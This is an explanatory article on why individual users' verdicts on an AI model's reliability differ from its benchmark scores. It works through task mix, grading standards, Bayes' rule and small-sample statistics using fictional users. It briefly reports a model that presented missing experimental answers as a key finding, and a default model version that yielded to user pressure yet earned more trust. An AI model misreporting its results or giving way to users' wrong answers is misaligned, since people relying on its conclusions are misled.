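# Why individual users and benchmark scores disagree about how reliable an AI model is

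## What a benchmark score and a user's verdict each measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a stated rule for grading the answers. Developers and outside testers run language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on these tasks and publish the share each model passes, which is its benchmark score. People who use a model at work or at home judge it by the answers they happen to get, and their judgement often differs from the score. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026), in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them AI specialists or other technical people, and 86% said they had at some point met a model that felt significantly different from what its scores would suggest. The question covered models that felt better than their scores as well as models that felt worse.

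Suppose a model scores 95% on a benchmark, passing 950 of its 1,000 tasks. Mara, an accountant, asks it tax questions and calls it unreliable. Tom uses the same model to plan trips and draft emails, has never checked an answer, and trusts it. Mara and Tom are invented, but surveys have found people like both. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month in 2025. In that group, 19% said they had received no false or inaccurate answers in the past 30 days, and another 19% said they had received them quite often or very often. Thirty-nine of the 1,000 never verified an answer and 14 always did. Respondents used different chatbots for different things, so some of the variation presumably comes from the products.

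Mara, Tom and the publisher of the score could all be right, since they may be talking about different things. Any of them could also be mistaken, and neither a precise score nor a person's experience deserves more trust by default.

### Reliability, failure and graders

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) takes its definition of reliability from the international engineering standards on dependability: an item's ability to do what it is meant to do, without failing, for a set period under set conditions. Measured numerically, reliability is the probability that a service will do what is required, without failure, over stated future use under stated conditions. A failure is an occasion when the service does not do what is required. The failure rate is the share of units, such as responses or conversations, that fail by a stated standard. The rate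 depends heavily on the unit. If 1 response in 100 fails, and failures are independent, roughly 1 in 10 conversations of ten responses will contain a failure.

A grader also has to decide whether an output failed. The grader can be an answer key, a program, an expert, another model, or the user. Zhao distinguishes a failure from the grader's judgement of it, because any grader, including an answer key or Mara, can miss failures and can mark acceptable outputs as wrong.

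On these definitions, a score of 95% summarises what happened on selected tasks under one scoring procedure, whereas reliability concerns what will happen when a particular person uses the model in future. Two people can run the same program and see different failure rates because one sends the inputs that trigger a fault more often. They differ in their task mix, meaning how often each kind of request occurs in their use. Nobody has yet validated the whole of Zhao's larger proposal for measuring all this in language models, but the definitions do not depend on it.

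### From the model to the score

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. They describe each benchmark as a chain: an ability to be measured, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim that rests on the result. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer matches the key exactly. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks reviewed used complete real-world tasks, and only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks. The reviewers also note that when designers borrow questions from an exam that bans calculators, the examiners have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with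 larger numbers.

The selection of test cases can also make a model look worse than its users will find it. Many benchmark designers deliberately collect difficult cases, which Zhao compares to testing software to find its faults. The number of faults found this way is a poor guide to how often users will encounter them. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that would each surface, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred of these faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years prevents 0.2.

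Then the model runs, usually on one wording of each task. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tests what happens under other wordings. On GSM8K the median score of 21 models was 93.8%, close to the score in the example. The median model failed at least one rewording of 18% of the questions it had answered correctly, and passed at least one rewording of 64% of those it had failed. So some of the 950 passes in the example would be failures under another wording, and some of the 50 failures would be passes. The 18% is not an estimate of how often a user's requests will fail because of phrasing, since it counts a question even if only one rewording failed.

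Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least part of the score. An exact-match grader will pass a tax answer with the right figure and a muddled explanation, but Mara might well reject that answer. It may also fail a correct answer in the wrong format, and 21.1% of the benchmarks require formats that can themselves be hard for models to produce.

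Finally, the testers average the results into a single figure, the proportion of correct outputs. The *New Report* on AI evaluation (2026) from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes two questions that this figure can answer: how well the model does on these particular items, and how well it would do on the wider population of similar ones. The second answer is more uncertain, and two models may differ clearly on the benchmark's own items but not on the wider population. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the 2025 review came with any uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

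Models can also fail in very different ways on tests with the same average score. NIST gives the example of two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On problems about simple tables, a model tended to perform the same way each time it was given the same question. On problems about logical validity, its results on a single question varied more. A user could therefore learn which table questions to avoid, but would find this harder with the logic questions. Some testers now require consistency for a pass. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the leading model scored 92.4%, which is not directly comparable to an ordinary score of 95%.

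These are only some of the ways a benchmark score can fail to mean what its readers think it means. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) lists 57, found by examining 26 benchmarks.

### From the model to the verdict

A user's verdict is one person's judgement of how far they can rely on a model, based on their own use. Like a benchmark score, it depends on a selection of tasks, though users rarely think of it that way. Respondents to a survey by Itzhak and colleagues mostly tried models on tasks from their own work. When they judged the outputs, 92% considered correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with the way they worked. An answer that passes a benchmark can therefore still disappoint a user if it is unclear or doesn't suit how they work.

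An experiment in the same paper shows how much this can matter. A language model rewrote coding problems from two benchmarks to suit a described user, and language models then judged two competing answers from that user's point of view. When the described user was a beginner, one model won 3% of the comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the personalised ones. It won 6% when the problems were reworded without being personalised. No actual beginner took part, so the experiment shows that the ranking can flip, but not how often it flips for real people.

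Users also supply the information the model works from. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios directly to three models, which named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When members of the public worked through the same scenarios with the same models, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and did worse than a control group who used web search or whatever else they liked.

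In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in about 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so part of the drop had already happened during the chat. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the models sometimes misread the information they did get. The rest of the drop came afterwards, when participants left correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which have long since been superseded, so the percentages shouldn't be assumed to apply to current models. Still, the same model's failure rate was about 5% when measured by its answers to complete descriptions and more than 65% when measured by people's conclusions after a chat.

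The user notices some of the errors in a model's answers. The people interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) could mostly tell when ChatGPT was wrong if they already knew the subject. When the subject was unfamiliar, one of them judged by whether the phrasing sounded odd. Mara knows tax law, so she notices mistakes that Tom would miss. She may also reject a correct answer because she doesn't know that a rule changed last year.

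Users also forget many of the answers they get. Hardly anyone keeps a log, and a correct answer gives the user little reason to remember it. When Mara says that the model "keeps getting things wrong", she is remembering a few failures and has no count of the answers that were fine. People draw different conclusions from such memories. Some of the same interviewees had expected high accuracy and grew cautious after noticing errors.

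No one yet knows whether verdicts formed in this way follow measured failure rates at all. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) present a ten-item questionnaire for what they call perceived reliability, which 193 people have used to rate chatbots. The researchers have not yet compared the ratings with any objective measure of error, and they call the relation between the two an open question.

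### Bayes' rule

The value of one of Mara's objections as evidence depends on the base rate of errors, which is how common errors are before anyone considers the objection. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the base rate with her objection.

Say that Mara reads 1,000 answers and that 50 are wrong, the same proportion as on the benchmark. She is a good judge: she rejects 80% of the wrong answers (hits) and only 10% of the correct ones (false alarms). That makes 40 justified rejections and 95 unjustified ones. Of her 135 objections, 40 are right, which is about 30%. As a formula:

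P(wrong | rejected) = P(rejected | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(rejected) = 0.80 × 0.05 / 0.135 ≈ 0.30

Her apparent failure rate, the share of outputs she judges wrong, rightly or not, is 13.5%. She would report that the model gets about one answer in seven wrong, when it actually gets one in twenty wrong.

The 5% came from the benchmark, and her tax questions may be harder, so it would be a mistake to dismiss her on these grounds. Suppose 300 of her 1,000 answers are wrong and she judges them exactly as before.

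| | 50 of 1,000 answers wrong | 300 of 1,000 answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers she rejects | 40 | 240 |
| Correct answers she rejects | 95 | 70 |
| All rejections | 135 | 310 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 30% | 77% |

Now most of her objections are sound, and her apparent failure rate of 31% is close to the true 30%. Anyone who uses the score to argue that Mara must be imagining the failures is assuming that her base rate matches the benchmark's, which is often the point in dispute.

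If 50 of the 1,000 answers Tom receives are wrong and he catches only the five that are absurd, the failure rate looks to him like 0.5% when it is actually 5%. He underestimates it by a factor of ten even though every objection he makes is justified.

### Harsher and more generous than the score

In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag (2026). Even so, 84% were using the tools or planned to. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) describes use as rising while trust falls. This distrust could equally be an overreaction to a few bad experiences or an accurate report from people whose work exposes the errors.

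Overly generous verdicts are easier to miss, because satisfied users seldom complain. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of one model by changing only its standing instructions. All four scored between 53% and 54.3% on a general-knowledge benchmark. On another benchmark, where a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first finished with 81.9% correct and the default version with 59.6%. Yet when 200 people discussed policy questions with one version each, they gave the accuracy-first version an average trust rating of 3.73 out of 5 and the default 4.26. The researchers measured accuracy and trust on separate tasks, so these people were not knowingly choosing errors, and the accuracy-first version's cooler tone may account for part of the gap in trust. Even so, a ranking by trust would have put the default version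 above one that kept to correct answers far better under pressure.

Uneven gaps in a model's knowledge can make users judge it either less or more reliable than its benchmark score suggests. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares a model's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, with planks that sag more the longer the span. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A walker who can see the pylons and steps only on the short spans experiences an average of 2 metres. These figures are theoretical, and they assume that a benchmark counts every span once while requests fall evenly along the bridge. Where those assumptions roughly hold, newcomers will find the model worse than its benchmark average and experienced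 users will find it better, and both groups will be right.

An investigator can start judging such a disagreement by writing down whose tasks it concerns and what counts as a failure. The next steps are to calculate how many failures one user should expect by chance and to look at what the benchmark score leaves out. The investigator can then examine which errors the user notices, whether the user ever finds out which answers were right, and how much the user concludes from one visible mistake. It also helps to check whether the service itself changed. If none of this explains the disagreement, the investigator can measure the failure rate again, using a method that both sides have accepted beforehand.

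## State the claim: whose tasks, and what counts as failure

"This model scores 95%" and "this model is unreliable" don't contradict each other as stated. Neither the publisher nor Mara has said whose requests they mean or what would count as a failure, so nobody can test either claim. An investigator can fix this by restating each claim with six parts: the users, their task mix, the unit (a response, a task or a whole conversation), the failure standard, the severity of the failures that count, and the version of the service. Mara, Tom and the details below are fictional.

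| | The published score | Mara | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Nobody in particular | Accountants with small-business clients | Tom |
| Task mix | 1,000 chosen tasks, each counted once | Four in five questions about tax | Travel and email |
| Unit | One answer | One client question, with any follow-ups | One finished plan or email |
| Failure | No match with the answer key | An answer she must correct before using it | A plan or email that doesn't work |
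| Severity | All failures count the same | Only errors that change the tax due | Only errors that cost him money or embarrass him |
| Service version | Developer interface, March | Her firm's app, October | Free app, past year |

Mara's complaint becomes something like "when accountants use the October app for client questions, more than one question in ten ends in a wrong answer about the tax". Tom's trust becomes "fewer than one in fifty of my plans and emails will go wrong in a way that causes me any loss". The publisher claims that the model matched the answer key on 950 of 1,000 tasks in March. All three claims could be true at once. Mara's and Tom's could also be false, which was hardly possible when they said only "unreliable" and "I trust it".

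Filling in the table tends to expose decisions the user hadn't made. A common one is whether a refusal counts as a failure. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 40 wrong and declines the other 60. Its failure rate is 4% if refusals are acceptable and 10% if they aren't. Mara may well prefer a refusal to a wrong figure, while Tom just wants a draft. Zhao cites a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues in which models adapted to follow instructions were right more often, but also avoided fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers. Users would disagree about whether that is an improvement.

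Severity matters because a single failure rate can count a clumsy phrase the same as advice that costs a client thousands. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates reliability from safety for this reason. A system that fails often but harmlessly is unreliable but safe, while one that rarely fails can be unsafe if those failures are catastrophic. If a user cares about both trivial and serious failures, a separate rate for each is better.

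For Zhao, the version of the service includes not only the model's name but also the provider's standing instructions to the model, the documents it can retrieve, the filters on its output and the routing that decides how the service handles a request. Mara's app and the developer interface may differ in any of these, so a test of one is only indirect evidence about the other.

### Why the user belongs in the claim

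Zhao argues that a model's reliability depends on its user as well as on the model itself. The argument starts with ordinary software, which doesn't wear out. If an unchanging program has a design fault, it will fail every time someone supplies the input that triggers the fault under the same conditions, and it won't fail on other inputs. Its failures are still described with probabilities because nobody knows all the inputs that trigger faults or which inputs will arrive next. The next input depends on who is using the program, so a probability of failure is incomplete until someone specifies the users. Language models add some randomness of their own, but their reliability depends on their users in the same way.

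The calculation is a weighted average:

failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each w is the share of a user's requests that are of one kind, and the shares add up to 1. Each f is the failure rate on that kind of request, judged by the stated standard. In Zhao's version for conventional software, the sum runs over individual inputs and each f is either 0 or 1, because the program either fails on an input or doesn't. For a language model, f can be any value between 0 and 1.

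Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues built a framework called HIP-LLM around this idea. In their evaluation, as Zhao reports it, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Suppose that 70% of a user's requests resemble the first test and 30% the second. The expected success rate is

0.7 × 90.9% + 0.3 × 55.2% = 80.2%

With the proportions reversed it is

0.3 × 90.9% + 0.7 × 55.2% = 65.9%

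The failure rates are 19.8% and 34.1%, so one user would see about 1.7 times as many failures as the other from the same model. These mixes are illustrative, as were those in the HIP-LLM evaluation, and GPT-4o is an old model. A newer model may have a much smaller gap between the two tests, and the choice of mix would then matter less.

This limits Zhao's position. If a model failed equally often on every kind of request, users who shared a failure standard would all get the same failure rate, whatever their task mix. Reliability varies between users to the extent that failure rates vary between kinds of request. A model that improves at everything becomes more reliable for everyone.

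### Testing whether the task mix explains a disagreement

Suppose that the 1,000 tasks behind the 95% score include 900 general questions, of which the model failed 18 (2%), and 100 tax questions, of which it failed 32 (32%). Tom never asks about tax, so he should expect a failure rate of about 2%. Four in five of Mara's questions are about tax, so hers should be

0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 32% = 26%

One published score of 95% is then compatible with a user who sees 98% and another who sees 74%.

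An investigator can also work backwards from the failure rate a user reports. If Mara reports that about one answer in five is wrong, solving 2% + 30% × w = 20% gives w = 0.6, so tax would have to make up 60% of her questions. The investigator can check this against her chat history. If tax makes up only 20%, the expected failure rate is 8%, and something else has to account for the other 12 points.

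No mix of these two kinds of question can produce a failure rate above 32% or below 2%. If Mara says that half of her answers are wrong, the task mix can't be the whole explanation. Her tax questions may be harder than the benchmark's, she may be counting answers as failures that the answer key accepts, or she may be mistaken about some of them. Likewise, Tom would have no grounds for believing that his failure rate is one in a thousand, because the model fails 2% of even the easier questions.

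All this assumes that "tax" in the benchmark means roughly what it means in Mara's office. It may not, since the category would cover both a textbook question about a standard deduction and a client with income in three countries. Wording and layout also vary within a category. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by as much as 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. That is the largest difference they reported, and it doesn't show how often real users run into a bad format. Still, if the categories don't explain the gap, an investigator should try dividing them more finely before concluding that Mara is wrong.

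The right level of detail also depends on who is asking. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues arrange tasks in a hierarchy, so that a company selling a model can look at its failure rate on all tasks, a programmer at its rate on coding, and a Python developer at its rate on Python alone. Their method uses results on one programming language to improve the estimate for another, which helps when there are few tests of that second language. It assumes each task begins in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones. Mara's follow-up questions break that assumption, because an early mistake can carry through the rest of a conversation.

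Few people know their exact task mix, and it can change, partly because people bring a model the tasks they already believe it can do. A range is often enough. If Mara thinks that tax makes up between 60% and 80% of her questions, her expected failure rate is between 20% and 26%. Both figures are far above the benchmark's 5%, so she can conclude that the score understates her failures without knowing her exact mix.

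The mix of tasks can also change which model comes out ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On the software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A programmer who found Fable 5.1 better would therefore have disagreed with the overall ranking but agreed with the more relevant benchmarks. That lead was small, though. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, up from 164, so a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that one model is better. Index points also aren't percentages of tasks, so putting them into the formula would not give a failure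 rate.

### Tests that look for faults

A benchmark of deliberately difficult cases has a task mix that matches nobody's use. Zhao calls testing to find faults this way debug testing and contrasts it with acceptance testing. In acceptance testing, testers treat the system as though it were already in service and check whether its failure rate under the expected use is low enough. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, in which the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres the learner does badly, and acceptance testing to the driving test. How often a learner stalls during a lesson on hill starts would be a poor predictor of how often they will stall on the way to work.

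A language model can have faults like the IBM ones that surface about once in 5,000 years. A benchmark full of obscure puzzles may reveal dozens of weaknesses that Tom will never encounter. But a model that mishandles one common kind of request, such as reading figures from a scanned invoice, might lose only one point on a benchmark and still cause Mara trouble every day.

Results from a deliberately difficult test can still help estimate how often a model fails in use if the tester knows how the test's mix of tasks differs from the user's. The tester weights each result by the user's share of that kind of task divided by the test's share. Tax makes up 80% of Mara's questions and 10% of the benchmark, so each tax result counts 8 times. General questions make up 20% of hers and 90% of the benchmark, so each of those counts about 0.22 times. The 32 tax failures count as 256 and the 18 general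 failures as 4, which gives 260 in 1,000, or 26% again.

The weighted estimate depends almost entirely on 100 tax questions, so it is less certain than a test of 1,000 tasks would suggest. Zhao also warns that weighting can't make up for kinds of request that the test left out. If the benchmark had no tax questions, reweighting its score couldn't produce a prediction for Mara. An investigator also needs to know how the designers chose the questions within each category. If they picked the hardest tax questions they could find, 32% would overstate the failure rate on ordinary ones.

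### When the tests pass and the user objects

Two people can agree on the tasks and still disagree about whether the model did them. Programming offers good evidence on this because a benchmark can check code automatically, while working programmers have their own reasons for accepting or rejecting it. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues, mostly bugs and requests for changes, from 12 open-source projects. A model writes a change to the code, which counts as a success if it passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer would decide whether to merge the change.

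For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects to review changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed code changes.) Only the grader changed, not the tasks or the models' code. The models had passed the automated tests in about 56% of their attempts at 95 issues, but the maintainers would have merged about 21%.

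Some of this gap comes from the maintainers' own strictness or inconsistency. METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, without telling them who or what had written each one, and they accepted only 68%. METR therefore treats 68% as the best score anyone could expect and divides each model's score by it, so a model whose changes the maintainers would merge 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the average gap between the tests and the maintainers is about 24 percentage points, and the maintainers would still reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

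The 68% means that nearly a third of the human work that had once met a project's standard failed when a maintainer looked at it again. On average, the maintainers judged the human changes to be about 90% of the way to acceptable, so much of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches. If professional reviewers vary this much, Mara might too. Before treating all her objections as model failures, an investigator could mix some of a trusted colleague's work in with the model's answers and ask her to mark everything without knowing who wrote what.

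Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works just as well. METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and the maintainers found a valid change for only one issue. This suggests overly strict tests explain little of the result in these three projects, although 27 issues are too few to rule out a rate several times higher.

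The failure rate depends on how serious a problem must be to count as a failure. The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which METR ranks as the least serious kind of failure. Someone writing a script for personal use might accept all of the second group, and their failure rate would then be closer to the benchmark's.

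The same breakdown can explain why a user sees no improvement when a score goes up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of 95 issues and Claude Opus 4 passed on 60, but the share of changes that maintainers would merge stayed almost the same. According to METR, the improvement was mostly from changes that failed the tests to changes that passed them but had poor code quality. A maintainer who said the new model was no better and a developer who pointed to its higher score would both have described it correctly.

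Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their code after a review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The maintainers worked without some of their usual automatic checks, but METR told them not to penalise missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap may be different today.

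### Sixty-five per cent of a task

More recently, Epoch AI has been testing models on work that its own staff do. In October 2026 it tried six models on 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart. Graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees, broken down into a list of requirements for each task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

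By that measure their failure rate was 35%. But Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if a person had submitted it, so the failure rate counted by whole task was 100%. Someone who wants a draft to improve could reasonably be pleased with the same work that would reasonably lead someone who wants to hand the job over to call the models unreliable.

In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A report with this mistake might meet many of the requirements on a list and still mislead anyone who relied on its conclusion. Hong and colleagues also suspect that the requirements the evaluated models met were often the easier ones.

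In November, Epoch tested six newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Two of the six, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on Epoch's work Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

The two models score about the same on the index, and Epoch could not hand over any task completely to either one. But they differ widely in how much of the work is left to fix: about 35% of the requirements for GPT-6.2 Astra and 18% for Fable 5.2. A user who spends the day correcting drafts could notice that difference, even though the index doesn't show it.

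The 17-point gap comes from a small set of tasks at one research organisation, Epoch, graded by its own standards. A law firm or a hospital might find a different gap or none. The test also leaves out some of Epoch's own work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An employee who mostly makes basic charts would have a much better experience than the test results suggest.

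### What a public benchmark is still good for

A defender of benchmarks could accept all of this and reply that no public test can match every user, because users' tasks and standards for failure vary too much. They could add that the point of a common test is that every model takes the same one. Zhao agrees that benchmarks are valuable for comparing models and for noticing when a new version is worse. METR likewise says that its results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

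With the formula, we can tell when such a comparison will hold for a particular user. If model A has a lower failure rate than model B on every kind of request, A is better for every task mix. If each model is better at some kinds of request, the better choice depends on the mix. Suppose A is the model that fails 2% of general questions and 32% of tax questions, and B fails 4% and 20%. On a benchmark with 10% tax questions, A fails 5% and B fails 5.6%, so A ranks first. The two fail equally often when one question in seven is about tax, and B is better for anyone who asks about tax more often than that. Mara, whose questions are 80% tax, would reduce her failure rate from 26% to 16.8% by switching to B.

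Publishers could therefore make benchmarks much more useful to individuals by reporting results for each kind of task alongside the average. Readers could then apply their own weights.

Different failure standards are harder to allow for, because nobody can reweight what the grader never recorded. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the automated tests on 61 and 63 of the 95 issues in METR's sample, yet the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. The reply on behalf of benchmarks is strongest when the user would accept roughly what the grader accepts. Otherwise, someone has to regrade at least a sample of the outputs by the user's standard, even if only to choose between two models.

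## Calculate how many failures one user should expect

Suppose the benchmark score is accurate for every user, so a model that scores 95% fails on 5% of each person's tasks on average. Users would still form very different impressions, because the number of failures each person sees also depends on luck and how much they use the model.

Call the failure rate p. One response is fine with probability 1 − p. If failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely, two responses in a row are fine with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Otherwise there is at least one failure, so

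P(at least one failure in n responses) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on 2% of responses and a user gets 30 responses a day, the chance of at least one failure in a day is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%. Over a five-day week of 150 responses, it is 95%. A user who complains that the model gets something wrong every week may therefore be using a model that is right 98% of the time. At two questions a week, the average wait for a failure would be about six months.

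Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate reliability as (1 − p)ⁿ. This value shrinks as n grows, so "98% reliable" is incomplete without a unit such as "per response" or "per week".

The same arithmetic applies to a job with several steps that must all succeed. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of success, the whole job succeeds 0.98²⁰ = 67% of the time, and a user who only sees finished jobs will find that one in three is bad. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the longest job that a model can finish with a given probability s:

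number of steps = ln(s) / ln(1 − p)

A job has an even chance of success at about 34 steps if each step has a 2% failure rate, 69 steps at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Improving from 98% to 99% therefore doubles the length of job a user can hand over with even odds, though the leaderboard score rises by only one point. A user who says a new model is far better when its score has barely moved could be right for this reason.

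### How luck alone produces opposite verdicts

If 20 tasks each fail with probability 5%, the average user sees one failure. The chance of seeing exactly k is given by the binomial formula, which multiplies the probability of any one such sequence by the number of ways to arrange it:

P(k failures) = C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 tasks fail. About 36% of users see no failures, 38% see one, 19% see two and 8% see three or more. For users who see three or more, the model fails on at least 15% of tasks, three times the true rate.

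If ten people in an office each give the model 20 tasks, the odds are slightly better than even that at least one person sees no failures and at least one other sees three or more. Those two could disagree about the model's reliability even though both remember their results accurately and the model is equally reliable for everyone in the office.

An investigator also has to ask how a complaint arrived. At a 5% failure rate, three failures in 20 would be mildly surprising if Mara was picked at random, but not if she was the unhappiest of 100 accountants at a firm and the only one who wrote in. Seven or eight of those accountants should have had three or more failures by chance.

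### When users have different failure rates

The calculations so far assume that every user has the same failure rate. That is unlikely, because users have different mixes of tasks. A beta-binomial model allows for this by first giving each user a failure rate drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes, and then generating that user's failures at that rate. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a / (a + b), so Beta(0.5, 9.5) has a mean of 5%, the same as before. Most users in this distribution have rates below the mean, and a few have much higher ones.

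| Failures in 20 tasks | Everyone at 5% | Rates vary, mean 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 56% |
| One | 38% | 20% |
| Two | 19% | 10% |
| Three or more | 8% | 14% |
| Five or more (included above) | 0.3% | 4.6% |

Users still average one failure each, but more than half now have none, and the share with five or more is about 18 times as high.

The 56% is the product of 20 probabilities, each the chance that a task succeeds given that all earlier ones did. The first task succeeds with probability 9.5/10. A user whose first task succeeded is slightly more likely to have a low failure rate, so the second succeeds with probability 10.5/11, the third with 11.5/12, and so on up to 28.5/29 for the twentieth. If the first task fails instead, the user is more likely to have a high failure rate, and the chance that their second task fails is 1.5/11, or 14%, compared with 5% for someone about whom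 nothing is known.

Failures are therefore concentrated among the same users. In this example, the median user has a failure rate of 2.4%, while the tenth of users with the highest rates are all above 13.6% and have about 42% of all the failures. The half with the lowest rates have only 8%. If the model's maker surveyed its customers, most would say that the model works and a minority would keep complaining, and both groups would be right. The minority would continue to have more failures the next month, which would not be expected if they had only been unlucky.

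The curve is only an illustration, and real failure rates may not follow it. But with counts from a few dozen users, an investigator can check whether rates vary between users. If everyone has a 5% failure rate and failures are independent, the variance of the number of failures in 20 tasks should be about 0.95. Under Beta(0.5, 9.5), it is 2.6. An investigator can't tell from a large variance whether some users bring harder tasks or just have stricter standards, so the same grader should judge everyone's outputs before anyone blames the model.

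### How little 20 tasks can show

Tom has sent 20 emails drafted by the model, and all of them were fine. To see what this rules out, look for the highest failure rate at which 20 successes in a row would still have a 5% chance. For n tasks this means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happened. They give it for samples above 30, and Tom has only 20 emails, for which the rule gives 15% and the exact answer is 13.9%. His perfect record is compatible with a model that fails on one email in eight. He would need about 150 successes in a row to support his claim that fewer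 than one in fifty goes wrong, and he would have to be sure he'd have noticed the failures.

Now suppose Mara has had 3 failures in 20 questions, an observed rate of 15%. The exact 95% interval, or Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from 3.2% to 37.9%. It contains every failure rate at which three or more failures and three or fewer failures each have at least a 2.5% chance.

The textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, gives an interval from −0.6% to 31%, but a failure rate can't be negative. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula for large samples, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it for small tests. In their simulations, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions, and if the model makes no errors, the interval has zero width. They find the exact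 interval unnecessarily wide and prefer the Wilson interval, which for Mara runs from 5.2% to 36%. The benchmark's 5% is just inside the exact interval and just outside the Wilson interval, so it would be unwise to settle the dispute on this evidence.

Mara's 20 questions are too few to settle which of the two main explanations is right. The last section estimated that her failure rate would be 26% if her tax questions were as hard for the model as the benchmark's. The probability of exactly three failures in 20 is 12% if the failure rate is 26%, and 6% if it is 5%. This evidence favours the higher rate by only two to one, and what the investigator already knows about Mara's mix of tasks can easily outweigh it.

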